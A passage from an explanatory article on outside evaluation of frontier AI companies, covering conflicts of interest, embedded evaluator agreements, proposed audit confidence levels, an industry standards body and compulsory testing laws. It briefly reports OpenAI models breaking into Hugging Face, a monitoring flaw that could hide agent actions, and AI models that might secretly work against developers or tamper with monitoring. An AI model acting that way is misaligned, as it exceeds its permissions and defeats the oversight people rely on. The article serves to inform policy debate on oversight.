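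METR has been unusually frank about its ties to AI companies. It disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products for free. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Apart from the free products, METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. It chooses its own methods and recently introduced a conflict-of-interest policy. Readers can consider these ties when judging METR's findings, but disclosing them does not remove them. They are also hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before evaluating AI for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

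Developers also influence what the public learns. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher into OpenAI to examine how it monitors its own AI agents. The researchers found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

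This valuable work is good evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company's cooperation and still find serious faults. Some secrecy was reasonable, and AI companies also worry that visiting evaluators might pass trade secrets to a rival. But outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had removed more than it needed to.

Evaluators also need employees to speak to them freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dispute alone could make staff more cautious with evaluators.

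Who pays outside evaluators also matters. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers, and SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs. Public bodies can pay instead. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that won a three-year European Commission contract to monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This income does not depend on pleasing a developer, but public money alone will not give the consortium access to an unreleased model.

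### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company with access similar to employees'. NPR called it the field's first embedded partnership of this kind. Besides the finished model, such evaluators could examine things such as how the company trained it and whether staff followed their own safety rules.

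The objection is that Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to use Anthropic's AI tools. A damaging report on Claude could hurt a product that Accenture's consultants promote. Neither company's press release addressed this, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment. A large consulting firm depends less on one AI developer than a small nonprofit does, so Accenture has some freedom to be critical. Still, since 2002 US law has barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, because of similar conflicts of interest. Anthropic and Accenture could have explained how they would keep the two kinds of work separate.

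Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised a similar arrangement on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help analyse and debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

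Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, six Apollo staff will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. METR and Redwood had no such right in July. However, if an employee tells Apollo about a problem in an interview, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

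thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher. It pointed out that OpenAI selects which staff Apollo can speak to, must approve the models, documents and researchers that Transluce sees, and gave METR a narrower task than METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but these criticisms rest on terms that OpenAI and the evaluators published themselves.

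Good access is of limited use without enough time. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated and spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

### Grading the audit

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state how much confidence it deserves, and they propose four levels.

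| Level | Typical length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and a little internal information | Hidden systems, and gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Safety documents, records of decisions, some training data, interviews with staff | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
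| 3, high | Several years | Every model and any process they choose | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for highly capable AI in general and level 2 as an early goal for the leading companies. On this scale, SecureBio's four days and Apollo's three days with Astra were too short even for level 1. Apollo's new four-month engagement comes much closer to level 2 in length and access, but it covers only one kind of risk.

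The case for the levels is that "independently tested" currently covers everything from a few days with a finished model to months inside the company. A stated level would tell a customer or an insurer where in that range the testing fell. The levels also encourage auditors to look at the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can assess one model correctly but miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company, which they call portfolio blindness. For example, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

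Cost is a weak objection to these audits, because developers that spend billions on computing can afford them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. A better objection is that the top two levels require tools that don't exist yet, so the dates in the table are largely guesses. Many of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that carry out evaluations or promote auditing, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

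The public could also misread the levels, which measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion. An auditor could conclude with level 3 confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a developer that advertised a "level 3 audit" without publishing the conclusion would tell customers very little about its safeguards.

### An industry standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing a joint body to test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He suggested a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

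A joint body could replace dozens of private contracts with one set of terms. If every member had to hand over its model 20 business days before launch, no company would fall behind the others by allowing proper tests. The body could update its tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. It would also be more stable than exchanges between rivals. Elon Musk of SpaceX's AI division proposed extending these exchanges to several American and Chinese companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already failed to agree on a second exchange between themselves.

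Critics quoted by CNBC object that companies would be writing their own rules, and compare this to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. This worry has some support. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's existing association, describes how its members can use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each developer to decide when they are appropriate.

The comparison with FINRA is also imperfect. FINRA has power because American brokers generally have to join it and a government agency supervises it. A club of AI developers would have neither advantage unless the government provided them, and a member that disliked a result could leave. To avoid some of these problems, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit that would supervise auditors instead of testing models itself. It would use government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's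 accreditation. That would help with the quality of audits, but it would not oblige any developer to hire an auditor.

### Making outside tests compulsory

Only a law could do that. Kokotajlo argues that it should require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. According to NPR, no such law existed in September 2026. The EU comes closest with its code of practice. Signatories must have independent experts assess their models for systemic risks, and must give those experts adequate access, information, time and resources. The code makes exceptions for a model already shown to be comparably safe to others and for a company that can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. As the Future of Life Institute summarizes it, the code doesn't define "adequate" time, so a developer could argue that four days was enough.

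In the US, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports it. The company has an incentive to do so, since the law would impose on its competitors a burden it has already started to bear. The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for its signers to use an outside auditor, but sets no penalty for those that don't.

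Compulsory testing would change the bargaining position Kokotajlo described, because a developer could no longer release a model without an evaluator. Whether that makes models safer depends on what happens after a bad result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants common ways of measuring risk, a duty to fix the faults evaluators find, and a way to tell the people affected when a model fails. Without these, she thinks evaluations could become a formality, and she points to the limits of outside assessment in finance and aviation.

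Another objection is that there are too few evaluators, but the shortage looks manageable for tests before release. Suppose eight developers each release four major models a year, and three specialist teams spend 20 business days on each model. That makes 96 engagements, or 1,920 team-days, which eight teams working 240 days a year could cover if the launches were evenly spaced. Launches tend to bunch together, so the work would take more than eight teams, but a field of a few dozen organisations could probably grow to meet the need. Audits that last months and cover a whole company would need far more people, all without ties to the companies, and such people are already hard to find.
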